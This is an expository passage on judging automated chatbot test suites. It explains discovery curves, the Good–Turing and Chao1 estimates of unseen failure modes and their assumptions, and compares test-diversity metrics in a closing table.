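Suppose one persona generator finds 30 modes in 500 tests and 40 in 1,000, while another finds 38 in 500 and 39 in 1,000. The second is better for a tester who can run only 500 tests, but the first finds more new modes in the next 500 and will probably be better for a longer run. The curve of modes found against tests run depends on the order of the tests, so it is best to average it over many random orders.

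When the curve of distinct failure modes found flattens, the test generator has nearly stopped finding new ones. If every persona writes fluent English, the curve will flatten even though the tests have missed the failures that occur only when users write in basic English. Comparing the failure modes found by different generators can reveal this gap, provided at least one generator finds the missing failures.

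*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats the search for failure modes as the problem of an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species remain undiscovered. A test corresponds to an insect and a failure mode to a species. In the 1940s, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the simplest estimate of what remains undiscovered, which Good published in 1953 (*Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, 2014).

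The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next test shows a new mode is

number of modes that appeared exactly once / number of tests.

If 1,000 tests reveal 40 modes, 12 of which appeared only once, the estimated chance that the next test reveals a new mode is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. This is because any of the 1,000 tests could equally well have come last, and the last test would have revealed a new mode only if no other test had shown that mode, which is true of 12 tests.

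More exactly, if mode i appears in a share p_i of tests, the average value of the estimate after n tests is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^(n−1). The average chance that the next test shows an unseen mode is slightly smaller, Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n. When one conversation can show several new modes, 1.2% estimates the average number of new modes per test, and the chance of seeing at least one can't be higher than that average.

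By this estimate, another 100 tests would reveal about 1.2 new modes on average, or somewhat fewer, since discoveries become rarer. The estimate does not show how many modes remain. Ecologists often estimate the total with a formula called Chao1, which starts with the number of modes found and adds the square of the number that appeared once, divided by twice the number that appeared twice. If 12 of the 40 modes appeared once and nine appeared twice, the total would be at least about 40 + 144/18, or 48. The eight missing modes would each appear in roughly one test in 670, and any of them could be more dangerous than the 40 already found.

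### What the estimate assumes about sampling

A Good–Turing estimate applies only to the process that produced the tests. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) contrasts inputs generated by a program with inputs from a population of users. The formula is the same for both, but it gives the chance that a user encounters an undiscovered defect only when the inputs come from users. For randomized personas, 1.2% is therefore the chance for the next draw from the attribute table, not for the next user.

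A tester who knows the real shares of users can reweight the estimate by counting each of the 12 tests as its weight, w(x)/q(x), instead of as 1. In the earlier example with four groups drawn equally often, the weights ranged from 0.08 for the smallest group to 2.8 for the largest. The estimate for real users would be about 0.1% if all 12 tests came from the smallest group and about 3.4% if they all came from the largest.

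The tests must also be independent draws from one fixed distribution, which rules out a search that adapts to earlier results. Böhme tried the estimates on AFL, a popular testing program that does adapt, and found that the bias was fairly low and shrank as the number of tests grew. This is encouraging, but it may not hold for simulated conversations, because AFL runs far more tests than anyone can run with them.

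Reusing personas causes a different error. Suppose the 1,000 tests came from 100 personas with ten prompts each. A mode that appeared three times, all with one persona, doesn't count as seen once, even though only one persona revealed it. The tester should count the modes that appeared with only one persona. If there are 20, each new persona would reveal about 0.2 new modes on average with its ten prompts, compared with 0.12 under the simple estimate.

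The estimate is an upper bound only on average, although Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas describe it as an upper bound. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. Their n is the number of defect reports, whereas n in the persona example is the number of all tests, including those without a failure. If 150 of the 1,000 tests had failed, each showing one mode, the estimated chance that the next *failure* is of a new kind would be 12/150, or 8%.

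A count of 12 also typically varies by chance by three or four from one sample to the next, so the 1.2% is uncertain by at least 0.3 or 0.4 percentage points.

### What it assumes about grouping failures

The estimate depends just as much on how testers group the failures. If they treat every pair of drugs as a separate mode, 30 modes might appear once, and the estimate would rise to 3%. If they merge everything into "bad medical advice" and "privacy violation", no mode would appear only once, and the estimate would be zero. Testers should settle on the grouping rule before looking at the results and have a second person apply it independently.

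They also have to keep every occurrence. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn against using a bug list with one entry per defect. With such a list, all 40 modes would seem to have appeared once, and the estimate would be 4%.

Errors by the judge model have a large effect on the estimate because a mistaken verdict often looks like a new, rare mode. If five of the 12 were false alarms, the estimate would drop to 0.7%. Reading all 12 conversations to check for false alarms takes little effort. Failures that the judge misses are harder to deal with because they are never counted.

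Even when no test has failed, Good–Turing gives an upper bound on the chance that the next test exposes an error, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018). The tester sorts all observed behavior, including harmless behavior, into kinds and estimates the chance that the next test shows a new kind. A first failure would be a new kind of behavior, so the chance of a failure can't be higher than the chance of a new kind. For a chatbot, this requires sorting ordinary replies into kinds, which is even more subjective than sorting failures.

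### What each measure can answer

The number of distinct modes found in a fixed number of tests comes closest to the standard, because it counts what the standard requires. Testers can still use the other measures to diagnose a suite, if they report enough information with the score for others to interpret it.

| Measure | What it answers | How it can mislead | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
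| Self-BLEU | How much wording the prompts share | Paraphrases improve it without testing a new danger | The number of different tasks and dangers |
| Embedding distance and Vendi score | How different the prompts look to one encoder | A small change that matters may barely register | The number of texts and results from a second encoder |
| Taxonomy coverage | How many listed categories have a test or a failure | It can rise with suite size, labels per text or a weaker target | Categories tried, categories with failures, and results at equal sample sizes |
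| t-way coverage | Which combinations of listed values the personas received | Coarse values raise it, and the simulator may not convey them | The full table and the share of values evident in the messages |
| Neuron coverage | Which parts of a network the tests activated | Activating more neurons may reveal no new errors | The failure modes found at equal suite size |
| Discovery curve | How many failure modes a method finds as testing continues | It can flatten while a blind spot remains | The grouping rule and modes that only other methods found |
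| Good–Turing estimate | How likely the next test is to show a new mode | It changes with the grouping and applies only to the same sampling process | The number of modes seen once, the number of personas and the sampling method |
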